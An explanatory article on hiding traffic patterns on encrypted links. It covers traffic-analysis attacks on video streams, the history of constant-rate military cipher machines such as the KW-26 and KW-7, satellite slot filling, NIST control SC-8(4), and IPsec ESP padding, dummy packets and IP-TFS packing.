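# Hiding traffic patterns on encrypted links with padding and constant-rate cover traffic

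## What does an encrypted link still reveal, and what could hide it?

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from messages without reading them. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the messages can still see who sends to whom, how much, how often and for how long, which is often enough to work out what the parties are doing. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) calls protection against this "traffic-flow confidentiality" (TFC), while military texts call it "traffic-flow security". A related military term, "transmission security" (TRANSEC), covers all measures that protect transmissions from interception and from exploitation by means other than codebreaking. Shirey gives frequency hopping as an example.

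To hide its traffic pattern, a sender can pad its messages to a common length, send meaningless messages between real ones, or transmit at a constant rate day and night, as military circuits have long done. Whether these methods are practical on a given link, and whether they hide the pattern, depends partly on how networks carry data.

### Packets, tunnels and layers

Computers send data in packets, which on most networks hold up to about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has a payload, which carries the data, and a header with the addresses routers need to forward it. HTTPS encrypts a web browser's payloads, but every device along the way can still read the headers.

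Organisations with several sites usually also build a tunnel between them, with a gateway at the edge of each site. When a machine at site A sends a packet to a machine at site B, gateway A encrypts the whole packet, including its header, and wraps it in a new packet addressed to gateway B. Gateway B removes the wrapping, decrypts the original packet and passes it on. Someone tapping the line sees only packets travelling between the two gateways.

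The network layer at which engineers encrypt traffic determines what stays visible. At the IP layer, where routers forward packets between networks, the usual tool is IPsec. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) specifies the packet format IPsec uses for encryption. After the outer IP header, an ESP packet carries two unencrypted four-byte fields. The first is an index that tells the receiver which keys and settings to use, and the second is a sequence number that in practice rises by one with each packet. Nearly everything after that is encrypted. An eavesdropper can therefore see the two gateways' addresses and the length and arrival time of every packet. The eavesdropper can also use the sequence numbers to count the packets sent, even if the tap missed some of them.

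Ethernet sits one layer down and moves data in frames between neighbouring devices. MACsec, the IEEE standard for encrypting those frames, works hop by hop, though one hop can be a carrier's line between two cities. It adds only a few bytes and very little delay, and it leaves each frame's source and destination hardware addresses (MAC addresses) unchanged. Seaman (2020), in *MAC Privacy protection*, a draft for the IEEE committee that maintains the standard, points out that these properties help an eavesdropper. An observer can still see addresses, frame sizes and timing, and can match them to particular users, to their reasons for communicating and sometimes to the content. Plain MACsec can expose more than an IPsec tunnel does, because the addresses on the frames may belong to individual devices. If routers stand at both ends of the link, the frames show only the routers' addresses.

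At the optical or circuit layer, equipment can encrypt the whole bit stream, including headers and the idle signal that fills the line between frames. According to Shirey, if the sender on any point-to-point link encrypts every data unit and fills all the gaps with random data, a wiretapper sees an unbroken stream of ciphertext with no packet boundaries to measure. This works only between two fixed points, because routers and switches have to read addresses, so traffic cannot pass through them in this form.

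### What an eavesdropper can measure

On a link with ordinary encryption at the IP or Ethernet layer, an observer can still see the size and timing of each packet, the total volume, the direction, the endpoints, and whether anyone is sending at all. Some of these are informative on their own. In Seaman's example, a frame's length reveals the size of a financial transaction. Silence can be informative too, since an observer who sees that a line is quiet every night can notice the one night it isn't, without any further analysis.

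Combinations of traffic features reveal more than single features do. In *NetShaper*, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that used the shape of encrypted traffic to recover which websites users visited, the content of their internet phone calls, and their medical and financial secrets. They also ran their own test with video.

The researchers put a video server on a rented Amazon machine in Oregon and a client on another in Montreal. The server held 100 YouTube videos at 720p resolution. The client streamed the first five minutes of each video 100 times over HTTPS while a recorder logged the packets, producing 10,000 traces. The researchers then cut each trace into one-second windows, added up the bytes in each window and divided each sum by the total for the trace. This reduced each trace to a list of at most about 300 fractions, removing individual packet sizes, timing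 finer than a second and the overall volume.

Sabzi and colleagues trained two classifiers to identify the video from a trace, using 80 per cent of the traces for training and the rest for testing. One was Beauty and the Burst, an existing neural network for recognising video streams. The other was their own temporal convolutional network, which takes in a longer stretch of the past at each step.

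| Videos to choose from | Accuracy of a random guess | Older classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | above 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | above 0.99 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The classifiers had trained on recordings of the same videos, sent between the same two machines and always captured from the first second, and the correct video was always one of at most 100 candidates. Björklund and Duvignau (2025) dropped most of these advantages in *Endangered Privacy*, which also explains why video is so easy to recognise. A streaming service cuts each film into segments of between two and fifteen seconds and compresses each segment only as far as its content allows, so a chase scene takes more bytes than a static one. Once its buffer is full, the player fetches a new segment each time the viewer finishes one, so the link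 carries bursts whose sizes follow that film's segment sizes.

Any player can look up those segment sizes before playback starts. Björklund and Duvignau used these sizes to fingerprint 242,000 videos from Amazon Prime Video, Max and the Swedish public broadcaster SVT in less than a day, without watching any of them. They then streamed randomly chosen videos from random starting points, and their system identified 898 of 900 streams over HTTPS. It identified 835 of 840 when the viewer sent everything through an encrypted tunnel, which hides even the name of the streaming service. It never named the wrong video in either test, and it produced no false matches on about 490 hours of unrelated traffic.

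They still benefited from assuming that the viewer was doing nothing else online, apart from the device's background traffic. A gateway that serves hundreds of people mixes their traffic, which makes each person's share harder to distinguish. Kent makes a similar point about ESP, whose TFC features generally work only if enough traffic flows between the gateways to conceal individual flows. But mixing doesn't hide the total traffic, so an office's working hours or its nightly backup would still be visible.

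### Padding, dummy packets and a constant rate

Padding means adding meaningless bytes to the encrypted part of a packet, so that a 90-byte packet and a 1,400-byte packet leave the gateway at the same length. This hides the packets' sizes but not their number or timing. A dummy packet is an encrypted packet with no real content. The receiver decrypts, recognises and discards it, but an eavesdropper without the key cannot tell it from a real one. (Some definitions of padding cover spurious messages as well as spurious bytes, including Shirey's "traffic padding" and NIST's *Traffic Flow Confidentiality (TFC) Padding*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute.) Dummy packets can fill a silence, but if a gateway only adds them on top of the real traffic, a large burst still stands out.

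A constant-rate link combines padding and dummy packets on a fixed schedule. Suppose a gateway sends one 1,500-byte packet every 120 microseconds, or 100 megabits per second. If real data is waiting when a packet is due, the gateway puts in as much as will fit and pads the rest. If the queue is empty, it sends a dummy packet. When data arrives faster than the schedule allows, the excess waits in the queue. An eavesdropper records 720 million evenly spaced packets of the same size each day, whether the office is busy or closed.

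*MAC Privacy protection* (2019), the IEEE 802.1 note that proposed adding privacy features to MACsec, describes a range of options. The lightest is to round frame lengths up to a multiple of some number, which may be enough to hide the size of a particular field. The heaviest is to send fixed-size frames at fixed intervals, which the note recommends when the spare bandwidth would otherwise go unused.

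### The ideal: independence

Let X stand for the real traffic, meaning the full list of packets with their sizes and the moments at which they reach the gateway. Let Y stand for what the eavesdropper records on the wire. Perfect hiding means that Y is statistically independent of X:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y), for every x and y.

To hide the traffic pattern completely, every possible pattern X of real traffic must be equally likely to produce the eavesdropper's recording Y. By Bayes' rule, P(X = x | Y = y) = P(X = x), so even a year of recordings gives the eavesdropper no reason to change their prior beliefs about the traffic.

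Y can vary and still satisfy the formula. *ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022), a system for links between an organisation's sites, aims for the same independence with a repeating pattern of packet sizes, for instance 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. This satisfies the formula as long as the switch keeps to the pattern whatever is in its queues. Random gaps between packets would also satisfy it if the gateway chose them independently of the queue. Independence fails when the sending rule depends on the real traffic, for example by increasing the rate as the queue grows. Some designs, including NetShaper's own defence, deliberately allow this and accept a limited leak to save bandwidth.

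When Sabzi and colleagues reshaped the traces of 40 videos to a constant rate, so that the traffic was independent of the video being sent, both classifiers' accuracy fell to 0.025, the same as guessing. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a link is safe. On 100 unprotected videos, the older classifier also did no better than guessing, while the newer one identified the videos from the same traces almost without error. A poor score may only mean that nobody has yet built the right classifier. Establishing independence therefore requires examining the rule by which the gateway decides what to send and when.

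If a link meets the criterion, the eavesdropper learns nothing about the sizes, timing or volume of the real packets, or about whether there are any. Each direction of the link has to follow its own schedule, because a steady stream of responses is little use if the requests travel undisguised.

The criterion does not cover three facts that an eavesdropper can still observe. The first is the link's endpoints. A tunnel hides which machines inside the two sites are communicating, but the outer packets must carry the gateways' addresses. The second is the link's existence, since a permanent stream of ciphertext between two buildings is rather conspicuous. The third is the maximum rate, which limits how much data can have crossed. In the example above, the eavesdropper knows that the sites exchanged at most 1.08 terabytes in each direction that day, but not whether they exchanged that much or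 nothing. The settings may also hint at the load the operator expected when choosing them. Seaman warns that finely tuned frame sizes and intervals can expose the intended mix of traffic.

These exceptions explain an apparent disagreement over the phrase "full TFC". Shirey reserves it for a service that conceals all traffic characteristics, and holds that only a point-to-point link can provide it, while a service across a shared network provides partial TFC at best. Hopps, in *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (2023), the standard for constant-rate IPsec tunnels, claims full TFC for tunnels that cross shared networks. Hopps defines TFC as hiding the size and frequency of traffic, whereas Shirey also includes hiding the endpoints. Hopps's claim is fair under the narrower definition, but an observer can still read the gateways' addresses.

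### The adversary

How well these defenses work depends on what the eavesdropper can do. From here on, we assume an eavesdropper who records the size, time and direction of every packet on the link for as long as they like. They may also delay or drop packets. They know how the gateways work and how the operator has configured them, but they cannot decrypt anything or access the gateways or the networks behind them.

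Meier and colleagues assume a similar attacker and argue that this is realistic. Long-distance cables cannot be guarded along their whole length, government agencies have tapped intercontinental fibres, and operators such as Amazon and Microsoft encrypt their links between sites for that reason. Their attacker can also inject and modify packets, which matters less where the receiver checks each packet's integrity and discards forgeries.

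An active wiretapper can delay and drop packets as well as listen, which can defeat a disguise that would fool a passive one. Sabzi and colleagues give an example in which the computers at either end, rather than the gateways, resend lost data. These computers resend any real data that goes missing but not the dummy bytes, because the gateways added those. An attacker who drops packets and watches what is resent could then separate the real data from the dummy bytes without breaking the encryption.

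## Why do military links transmit all the time?

By the early 1950s, before packet switching, British and American signals staff ran some teleprinter circuits day and night, whether or not anybody had a message to send. (A teleprinter is a typewriter that sends each keystroke over a wire or radio channel to a machine that prints it at the other end.) Boak (1973) explains why in *Fourth Lecture*, one of a series of classified talks for newcomers at the US National Security Agency (NSA). A government preparing a secret operation in a remote place will almost certainly exchange a rush of messages with that place beforehand. An opponent who notices the rush can be on guard without reading any of the messages. Call signs, routing indicators and the number, length, format and direction of the messages all help the opponent. The remedy is to send ciphertext, or something that looks exactly like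 it, all the time.

### The same key stream for messages and silence

The method goes back to 1917, when Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at the telephone company AT&T, found a simple way to encrypt teleprinter traffic. *Securing Record Communications* (Klein, 2003), an NSA history of a later cipher machine, describes it. The teleprinter code represents each character as five elements, recorded on paper tape as holes or blanks. Vernam combined the message tape, element by element, with a second tape of random elements, the key. The receiver combined the incoming signal with an identical key tape, which cancelled the key and left the message.

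Boak works through an example, shown here with 1 for a hole and 0 for a blank. The machine sends 1 where the message and key match and 0 where they differ. (Most modern equipment sends 0 for a match, which works equally well.) When no message is waiting, the machine sends the key itself. This is equivalent to encrypting a character of five 1s, because combining a key element with 1 leaves it unchanged. The letters below are Boak's, and the idle character follows the same rule.

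| What the sender has | Input | Key | Sent on the line | Receiver recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 11000 | 01100 | 01011 | 11000 |
| Letter R | 01010 | 11000 | 01101 | 01010 |
| Nothing | 11111 | 10010 | 10010 | 11111 |

In the teleprinter code, five 1s stand for the "letters shift", a control character that prints nothing. The receiving machine therefore doesn't need a separate signal to mark the end of a message. It keeps combining the incoming stream with its key and prints nothing as long as the result is letters shifts.

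An eavesdropper sees only what the machine sends on the line. Suppose each key element is an independent coin toss. If the input element is 1, the machine sends 1 whenever the key element is 1, which happens half the time. If the input is 0, it sends 1 whenever the key element is 0, which also happens half the time. So

P(sent = 1 | input = 1) = P(sent = 1 | input = 0) = 1/2.

Because the tosses are independent of one another, any given string of elements is as likely to appear during a battle order as during an idle hour. This meets the independence criterion exactly, as long as the timing of the elements doesn't depend on the traffic either.

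Boak explains that in early tape machines, the receiver deciphered each character as it arrived, moved its key tape on one position and waited for the next. If the radio signal faded and a character was lost, or a stray pulse moved the tape when nobody had sent anything, the receiver's tape fell out of step with the sender's and the receiver printed gibberish until the operators restarted. Engineers therefore designed synchronous machines, which step at a fixed rate once they have started together, so a short fade spoils one letter and the next one comes out correctly.

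The machines stepped at a fixed rate for reliability, but hiding the traffic also requires a fixed rate, so that the typist doesn't determine when the machine steps. Filling the gaps with key was then a small addition. Boak lists it as a separate feature that only some of the machines had.

Sending bare key is safe as long as nobody uses that key again. An eavesdropper who recorded an idle hour would have that hour's key in the clear and could read any later message encrypted with the same stretch of tape. With a true one-time tape, operators prevent this by destroying the tape after one use.

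### The cost of silence in tape

After the Second World War, the US intelligence agencies relied on a British one-time-tape machine, the 5-UCO. According to Klein, it worked well because it was fully synchronous, so relay stations could regenerate its signal electrically along a chain of shortwave radio links. It also provided traffic-flow security. But running it around the clock used what Klein calls "mountains" of key tape. All of it had to be generated, checked, distributed, accounted for and destroyed, so the agencies reserved the machine for their most sensitive traffic.

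Boak's figures for American tape show how much of this burden came from the idle hours. An eight-inch roll held 100,000 characters, lasted about 166 minutes at 100 words a minute and cost $4.55. A circuit that transmitted continuously would use 8.6 rolls a day in each direction, or about $39 worth, and both ends needed a copy. If the same circuit transmitted only two hours of real messages a day, it would use less than one roll, or about $3.30 worth. Hiding the pattern therefore multiplied the tape bill by twelve, though it used no extra line capacity because the line was already there.

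The obvious solution was to generate the key at each end of the link. If both ends had a machine that produced the same long, unpredictable sequence from the same starting position, the courier would only have to deliver the settings. American designers were already working on this in 1942. Their first attempt, SIGTOT, generated key with rotors. Boak recalls that each machine eventually needed a stock of at least 30 rotors, so the agency shipped truckloads of rotors instead of carloads of tape.

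### The KW-26

When NSA set out to replace the 5-UCO in the early 1950s, it chose an electronic key generator but kept two features of the old machine, Vernam's rule for combining key with message and traffic-flow security. Hiding traffic patterns was therefore a design requirement from the start. NSA tested a vacuum-tube version in 1954, and the Burroughs Corporation developed one that did most of its logic with small magnetic cores. Klein dates the first deliveries of this machine, the KW-26, to 1957. The initial order of 1,500 units went mainly to CRITICOMM, the network that carried signals intelligence. Later orders brought the total above 15,500, according to Crypto Museum's online reference page *KW-26 Romulus*.

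According to Boak's *Fifth Lecture*, operators inserted a punched card each morning that cost three cents and replaced about $20 worth of tape. (That is roughly half the cost of a full day's tape at the price above, so Boak may have been thinking of circuits that ran for part of the day, or of cheaper tape.) At 100 words a minute, a full day's transmission uses 4.3 million key elements. The generator produced them all from that one card, so transmitting through idle hours required no extra key material.

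The guarantee became weaker in one respect. A one-time tape is random, so no amount of computing helps the eavesdropper, but a generator has a finite number of settings, and its output looks random only to someone who cannot find the right one. The lecture explains that security then depends on having so many settings that hundreds of computers running for years could not try them all. The recording is therefore independent of the traffic only for an eavesdropper with limited computing power, as with every modern link encryptor that generates its key from a short secret.

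The KW-26's designers also allowed for mistakes by using only one in every 32 elements of key the machine generated. If someone used a card twice, only a small part of the two key streams would coincide, which Boak considered too little for codebreakers to exploit. Reusing a card took some effort, because a knife cut it in half when the operator opened the reader. Discarding most of the key also meant that an idle line, which carries bare key, exposed only a small sample of the generator's sequence.

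In March 1973, NSA had 336 of these machines running all the time at its Fort Meade headquarters. Each handled traffic in one direction between one pair of stations, so two-way traffic required two machines at each end.

### Staying in step

A circuit that depends on two machines counting together is vulnerable to sudden changes in delay. If the path between them becomes longer, perhaps because the radio signal starts to take a different route, every element might arrive three positions late. The receiver then combines each element with the wrong part of the key. A fade spoils only a letter or two, but this shift turns everything that follows into gibberish, even though every element has arrived intact.

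Operators of the 5-UCO could correct for sudden shifts in delay by hand. Klein describes how they "walked" the receiving tape forwards or backwards, by a character or a single element at a time, until readable text appeared. The KW-26 had no such tape, so in trials on CRITICOMM each shift forced the two stations to coordinate a restart. It otherwise did very well in the trials.

NSA addressed this with a separate box, the HW-8, which sat between the incoming line and the receiver and could delay the signal by up to 21 elements. The operator started with a delay of 11. If the path then grew by three elements, the operator cut the delay to eight to restore the original total, and added delay if the path became shorter. In practice nobody knew the size of the shift, so the operator tried settings until the text made sense. The sender had to repeat whatever had been garbled, but adjusting the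 delay avoided a restart about 90 per cent of the time. NSA and the US Navy bought about 450 of the boxes.

Broadcasting to ships made the problem harder because the Navy wanted hundreds of receivers to pick up one continuous encrypted transmission, and wanted a ship to be able to join at any hour without transmitting. NSA built the KW-37 for this, using clocks instead of the usual exchange between sender and receiver. The transmitter started its key generator at a fixed time each day, say eight in the morning. A ship joining at noon set its clock, started its own generator at the eight o'clock position and ran it at 570 times normal speed. At that speed, it would make up the four hours in about 25 seconds. It then locked on to timing signals in the broadcast.

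The drawback of this scheme was that the transmitter could not stop without making every clock in the fleet wrong. Each transmitter therefore had three identical key generators and used whatever output at least two of them produced. During early tests, the Navy found that a generator could keep running with some of its circuit boards removed. When testers removed the same boards from two of the three generators, those two produced identical faulty key, so the transmitter used it and the good generator's alarm went off. The designers added interlocks so that a generator with missing boards would not run.

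### Machines that fell silent

The KW-7, a smaller machine for units in the field, did not transmit continuously. Stations on a KW-7 network took turns on one channel, and a station that never stopped sending would have kept all the others off it. Hundreds of stations could share one day's settings because the machine added fresh random material from a noisy diode at the start of every message, so each message was encrypted with a different key. NSA expected to have 38,000 KW-7s by the end of production, more than twice the number of KW-26s.

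As a result, the KW-7 sent nothing between messages. Crypto Museum's *KW-7 Orestes*, which draws on maintenance manuals and former users' memories, reports that an eavesdropper could see exactly where each message began and ended. To start a message, the operator held down a SEND button for a few seconds while the machine transmitted a random stream that synchronised the other end. Some operators reportedly put a rubber band around the button to keep the stream running between messages, and aircrews wedged in the cap of a ballpoint pen. The aircrews did this mainly because they had trouble keeping the machines synchronised in flight, but it also obscured where messages began and ended. How well it did so would depend on whether an interceptor could tell the synchronising stream from ordinary ciphertext, which is unclear from the recollections.

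Continuous encryption seems to have helped in at least one case, though other changes make its effect harder to judge. Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, describes reconnaissance drones that the United States flew over North Vietnam from bases in the South. By late 1966 only about half were coming back, and each cost about $500,000. NSA was sure that the air defences knew roughly where and when the drones would arrive. A team of security specialists traced the leak to a voice link between Bien Hoa, where the mother ships took off, and Da Nang, where the recovery aircraft waited. Staff used the link to discuss flights, sometimes a week or more ahead, with only a weak code for protection. The messages followed set formulas, which helped codebreakers, and their varying lengths and priorities could be used for traffic analysis.

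The team replaced the code with a pair of KW-26s, and losses fell sharply from the next day but rose again a few months later. This time the investigators blamed the mother ships' distinctive call signs, which anyone could hear on the radio. New call signs helped for a few weeks. Losses stayed low only once the aircraft carried voice encryption, with one or two drones a year lost to enemy action, down from two or three a week.

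We can't tell from the first drop how much the constant stream contributed, because the KW-26 also replaced a code that the North Vietnamese could probably read. Boak adds that the drones became more manoeuvrable and that the Americans did more to jam enemy radar. The call signs are better evidence of what a protected link leaves exposed, because the opponent found the same information in another transmission even though the circuit between the two bases was secure.

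### Why a constant rate is nearly free on a dedicated circuit

Comparing the KW-26 with the KW-7 makes the economics fairly clear. When two stations have a circuit to themselves, the whole line is paid for and nobody else can use its idle time, so filling that time takes no capacity from anyone. The constant rate also delays messages little. A teleprinter message always travels at the speed of the line, and the next real character can replace the next character of idle key. On a shared channel or network, every dummy transmission uses capacity that somebody else might want, and a later section calculates how much capacity this takes.

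Dedicated circuits still had running costs. Tape was the largest until the key generator replaced it. Electricity was another. Klein gives the KW-26's power consumption as one kilowatt, so the machines at Fort Meade must have drawn about a third of a megawatt around the clock. A radio transmitter that never stops is also easy to find. This hardly matters for a headquarters whose location everybody knows, but for a ship or a patrol it may be a worse leak than the traffic pattern. The Navy's broadcast avoided the problem by having the shore station transmit continuously while the ships only listened.

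### Satellite links

The closest satellite equivalent of a leased teleprinter line is a "single channel per carrier" link, on which one ground station has a radio frequency to itself. A bulk encryptor between the station's network equipment and its modem encrypts the whole stream, including the idle signal, and the modem transmits the result continuously. A listener anywhere under the satellite's beam can measure the carrier's frequency, power and data rate, and can tell when it turns on, but cannot tell how much of the link's capacity is in use.

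Many satellite networks can't give every site its own carrier, so they divide one into short time slots, which a central hub assigns to terminals according to how much each has to send. Matching slots to the load is efficient, but it also reveals the traffic pattern. Suppose a network has 100 slots a second. If a listener finds bursts in about 12 of them on ordinary nights and then in 85 one night, the listener can tell that something has happened, even though the contents of the bursts are encrypted.

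To fix this, the hub assigns every slot to some terminal, and terminals with nothing to send transmit encrypted filler, so all 100 slots are full every second. The network must also encrypt the hub's slot plan and the terminal addresses in each burst, or a listener could read which terminals had more slots. Even then, a listener who can tell the transmitters apart by small differences in power, frequency or timing could count each terminal's slots. If each terminal had a fixed share, those counts wouldn't reveal changes in its traffic, but the network would lose the flexibility that made sharing attractive.

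The signal from the hub needs similar treatment. A hub usually transmits continuously, in frames, and fills any gap with dummy frames. In commercial equipment, these commonly follow a fixed pattern, so a listener can pick them out and subtract them. Filling the dummy frames with random or encrypted data makes them look the same as frames with real contents.

Signing on is harder to disguise. A terminal that has just switched on has no slots yet, so it announces itself in one reserved for newcomers. A cluster of announcements may mean that a unit is setting up its equipment before an operation. Terminals that are already online can send dummy announcements, but if they add them at random, a rush of real ones will still raise the total. The hub can prevent this by deciding in advance which of the reserved slots will contain an announcement. It offers each of these slots to a terminal waiting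 to join or, if there is none, tells an online terminal to send a dummy. The dummies should also copy the slight errors in timing and frequency that a real newcomer makes before the hub has corrected it.

All the terminals have to read the hub's slot plan, so they need a common key for this layer. Someone who captures one terminal with its key could uncover the traffic pattern of the whole network. Users usually encrypt their data separately before it reaches the terminal, so the contents would stay safe.

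Satellites that relay data for one another can also reveal information through the timing of their transmissions. *Traffic Flow Analysis Defense*, part of a space security guide by the US research organisation Aerospace Corporation, notes that a spacecraft's radio uses more power than its other components. To save power, spacecraft transmit only at regular intervals or when they have detected something. A satellite that collects data from its neighbours and passes it to the ground is active more often than they are, so a listener can identify it as a valuable target. Transmitting at regular intervals hides when a satellite has detected something. Constant transmission would also hide the difference between the satellites, but it would use the power that designers want to save. The guide recommends padding or otherwise obscuring the volume, duration and regularity of traffic where the value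 of the link and the attacker's abilities justify it.

### Official definitions and controls

Military and civil agencies have not always used the same terms. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the US government's classified networks, publishes a glossary partly to reconcile those used by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and civil bodies such as NIST. Aerospace Corporation's *SC-8(4)* describes TRANSEC as protection against interception, disruption of reception, deception, and the gathering of intelligence from "signal parameters or message externals". Externals are the visible features of a message, such as its addresses and length. Traffic-flow security falls under the last of these protections. A frequency-hopping radio that resists jamming therefore counts as TRANSEC even if it falls silent between messages, so a buyer who sees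 the word on a product still has to ask what the link does when idle.

In the 1980s the KG-84, a much smaller solid-state encryptor, began to replace both the KW-26 and the KW-7. NSA's published history ends at about that point and doesn't cover how the government's current link encryptors behave on an idle line. The best public guide to that is the government's requirements for its systems.

That requirement appears in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems. Control SC-8 covers the confidentiality and integrity of data in transit. STIG Viewer, a website that reproduces government security requirements, carries an earlier version with optional enhancements to this control. One requires cryptographic protection of message externals. Another, SC-8(4), requires an organisation to use cryptography to "conceal or randomize communication patterns" unless it has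 chosen to protect the line physically instead.

In an explanation reprinted by myctrl.tools, NIST defines these patterns as the frequency, periods, predictability and amount of communication, and warns that changes in them can have intelligence value. The control applies to both internal and external networks, wherever unauthorised people might be able to observe the link. The physical alternative is a "protected distribution system", which is cabling that the organisation guards well enough to keep wiretappers away.

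NIST suggests meeting the control by encrypting the link and transmitting in "continuous, fixed, or random patterns". A KW-26 circuit or a satellite network that fills every slot would qualify. Random patterns are easier to get wrong, because adding random dummy packets to the real traffic would not hide a burst.

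## How does IPsec hide packet sizes and timing?

An organisation that connects its sites over the internet or a carrier's shared network has no circuit it can keep full of ciphertext the way the KW-26 did. Its gateways can only send packets through routers it doesn't control. Two Internet Engineering Task Force standards, published as Requests for Comments (RFCs), set out what the gateways can do instead. RFC 4303, Kent's 2005 specification of ESP, provides padding and dummy packets. *RFC 9347*, by Hopps in 2023, adds IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS), a more efficient way to run a tunnel at a constant rate.

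### Padding a packet

ESP has an ordinary padding field, which is mainly for alignment rather than for hiding packet lengths. Many ciphers work on fixed-size blocks, so the sender has to fill the last block, and the encrypted part must also end on a four-byte boundary. The sender puts the padding after the data, followed by its length. That length is stored in one byte, so the padding can't exceed 255 bytes.

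The 255-byte limit on this padding is enough to fill a cipher block but often too small to hide a packet's length. For example, if a gateway is meant to make every packet look 1,400 bytes long, it can pad a 1,200-byte packet to that length, but it can pad a 90-byte packet only to 345 bytes. Kent therefore tells implementers not to use the padding field for traffic-flow confidentiality.

In *xfrm*, a message to the Linux developers' mailing lists, Xu (2010) questioned one attempt to get round the limit. Martin Willi, a developer of the IPsec program strongSwan, was adding length-hiding to Linux and wanted it to work with older equipment that understood only the ordinary field. Willi explained that adding the full 255 bytes to every small packet would be useless, because an eavesdropper could subtract 255 from each length. Willi instead proposed adding a random amount, which would let an eavesdropper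 know the length only to within 255 bytes, but conceded that this was not optimal. Xu asked whether any research supported the scheme and objected that the code drew its random numbers from an insecure generator. Random padding also stops hiding the length when an application sends hundreds of packets of the same length, because an eavesdropper can soon work it out from the shortest and longest padded versions.

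The 2005 standard solves the problem with a second stretch of padding, which Kent calls TFC padding and which can be as long as the sender likes, within the limits of the packet. Inside the encrypted part of an ESP packet, the order is:

1. the inner packet
2. the TFC padding
3. the ordinary padding (0 to 255 bytes)
4. one byte giving the length of the ordinary padding
5. one byte, called "next header", giving the type of the contents.

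TFC padding needs no length field because every IP packet's header contains the packet's total length, which the receiver can use to find where the padding starts. To send a 90-byte packet in a 1,400-byte space, gateway A appends about 1,310 bytes of padding and leaves the length in the inner header at 90. Gateway B decrypts everything, finds the last few fields by counting back from the end, reads the length from the inner header, forwards the first 90 bytes and discards the rest. The padding can contain any bytes, since gateway B discards them unread.

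TFC padding always works in a tunnel, where the encrypted part begins with a complete IP packet whose header gives its length. ESP also has a "transport mode" for two computers that talk directly, which leaves the original IP header unencrypted. In that mode, the padding works only if the next protocol inside has a length field. UDP, which carries most internet calls, has one, but TCP, which carries most file transfers, doesn't. The two ends also have to agree on TFC padding when they set up their keys, because receivers built before 2005 may not handle it.

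### Dummy packets

The receiver recognises a dummy packet by its "next header" byte. In a tunnel, this byte is normally 4 for an inner IPv4 packet or 41 for an inner IPv6 packet. A value of 59 means that nothing follows, and the receiver discards the packet without reporting an error. The byte is encrypted, so an eavesdropper can't read it.

Apart from that byte, a dummy packet must look like a real one. It carries the same index as the real packets, takes the next sequence number and ends with a valid integrity check, but its contents can be random bytes. Sequence numbers are sent unencrypted, so anyone watching the link could pick out dummies that had none or were numbered separately.

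Kent's standard requires every implementation to be able to create and discard dummy packets. It only recommends support for traffic flow confidentiality (TFC) padding and for controls that let an administrator turn either feature on. A product can therefore comply without ever sending a dummy packet in actual use.

The standard doesn't prescribe when to send dummies either. Kent mentions inserting them at random intervals, or delaying real packets and adding dummies so that the combined traffic follows a chosen statistical distribution. Sending enough dummies to keep the rate constant would be the most secure option. If all packets were also the same size, the tunnel's traffic would look like the output of a link encryptor. But Kent considers this unlikely to be practical in many settings, particularly for a site with several open tunnels.

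Suppose a head office has a line of 1 gigabit per second and tunnels to 20 branches. If the tunnels run at equal constant rates, each gets at most 50 megabits per second and uses that capacity even when its branch has nothing to receive. If one branch needs 400 megabits per second for an hour while the other 19 are idle, it still gets only 50. Constant-rate tunnels therefore lose the main benefit of packet switching, which is sharing a line according to need.

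The 2005 method has a second weakness, even with a single tunnel. Each outer packet can hold only one inner packet, so a gateway that sends 1,500-byte packets at a constant rate must use a whole packet for every 40-byte acknowledgement. The line can therefore be full while carrying almost no data. IP-TFS fixes this weakness but not the first.

### Packing a constant stream

Hopps distinguishes AGGFRAG, a method of packing packets, from IP-TFS, which uses that method to hide traffic patterns. AGGFRAG, short for "aggregation and fragmentation", lets one outer packet contain several inner packets, or part of one. IP-TFS uses AGGFRAG with outer packets of a fixed size, normally sent at a constant rate. A program can therefore implement AGGFRAG and still hide very little.

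To set up an IP-TFS tunnel, the operator chooses a bandwidth. The operator can also choose the size of the outer packets, or let the gateway probe the path for the largest packet it will carry. The sending rate follows by division:

packets per second = bandwidth ÷ packet size.

For 300 megabits per second and 1,500-byte packets (12,000 bits each), that makes 25,000 packets per second, or one every 40 microseconds.

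At each tick, the gateway fills one outer packet from its queue. It treats the waiting packets as one long string of bytes and cuts the string wherever the outer packet is full, even in the middle of an inner packet. It adds padding only if the queue runs out, or if the receiver has refused to accept split packets.

The receiver has to find where each inner packet starts. Each payload therefore begins with a four-byte header, and two of those bytes give the number of bytes before the next inner packet starts. The first four bits of any IP packet contain its version number, 4 or 6, and its header gives its length, so the receiver can step from each packet to the next. If it finds a 0 where the version should be, the rest of the payload is padding.

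Hopps gives an example with five inner packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes. Each outer packet has room for 1,400 bytes after the four-byte header.

| Outer packet | Contents | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 750 bytes of the first packet, then 650 bytes of the second | 0 |
| 2 | The last 100 bytes of the second, all of the 60- and 240-byte packets, then 1,000 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet | 100 |
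| 3 | The next 1,400 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet | 2,000 |
| 4 | The last 600 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet, then 800 bytes of padding | 600 |

The offset of 2,000 is the number of bytes of the large packet still to come, counted from the start of outer packet 3. This is more than the 1,400 bytes that an outer packet can hold, so nothing new can start in outer packet 3, and the receiver should look 600 bytes into the following one.

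Four outer packets carry 4,800 bytes of real data and 800 of padding. The 2005 method would need seven. The four smaller packets would take one outer packet each, and the gateway would have to break the 3,000-byte packet into three pieces, each with its own copy of the IP header.

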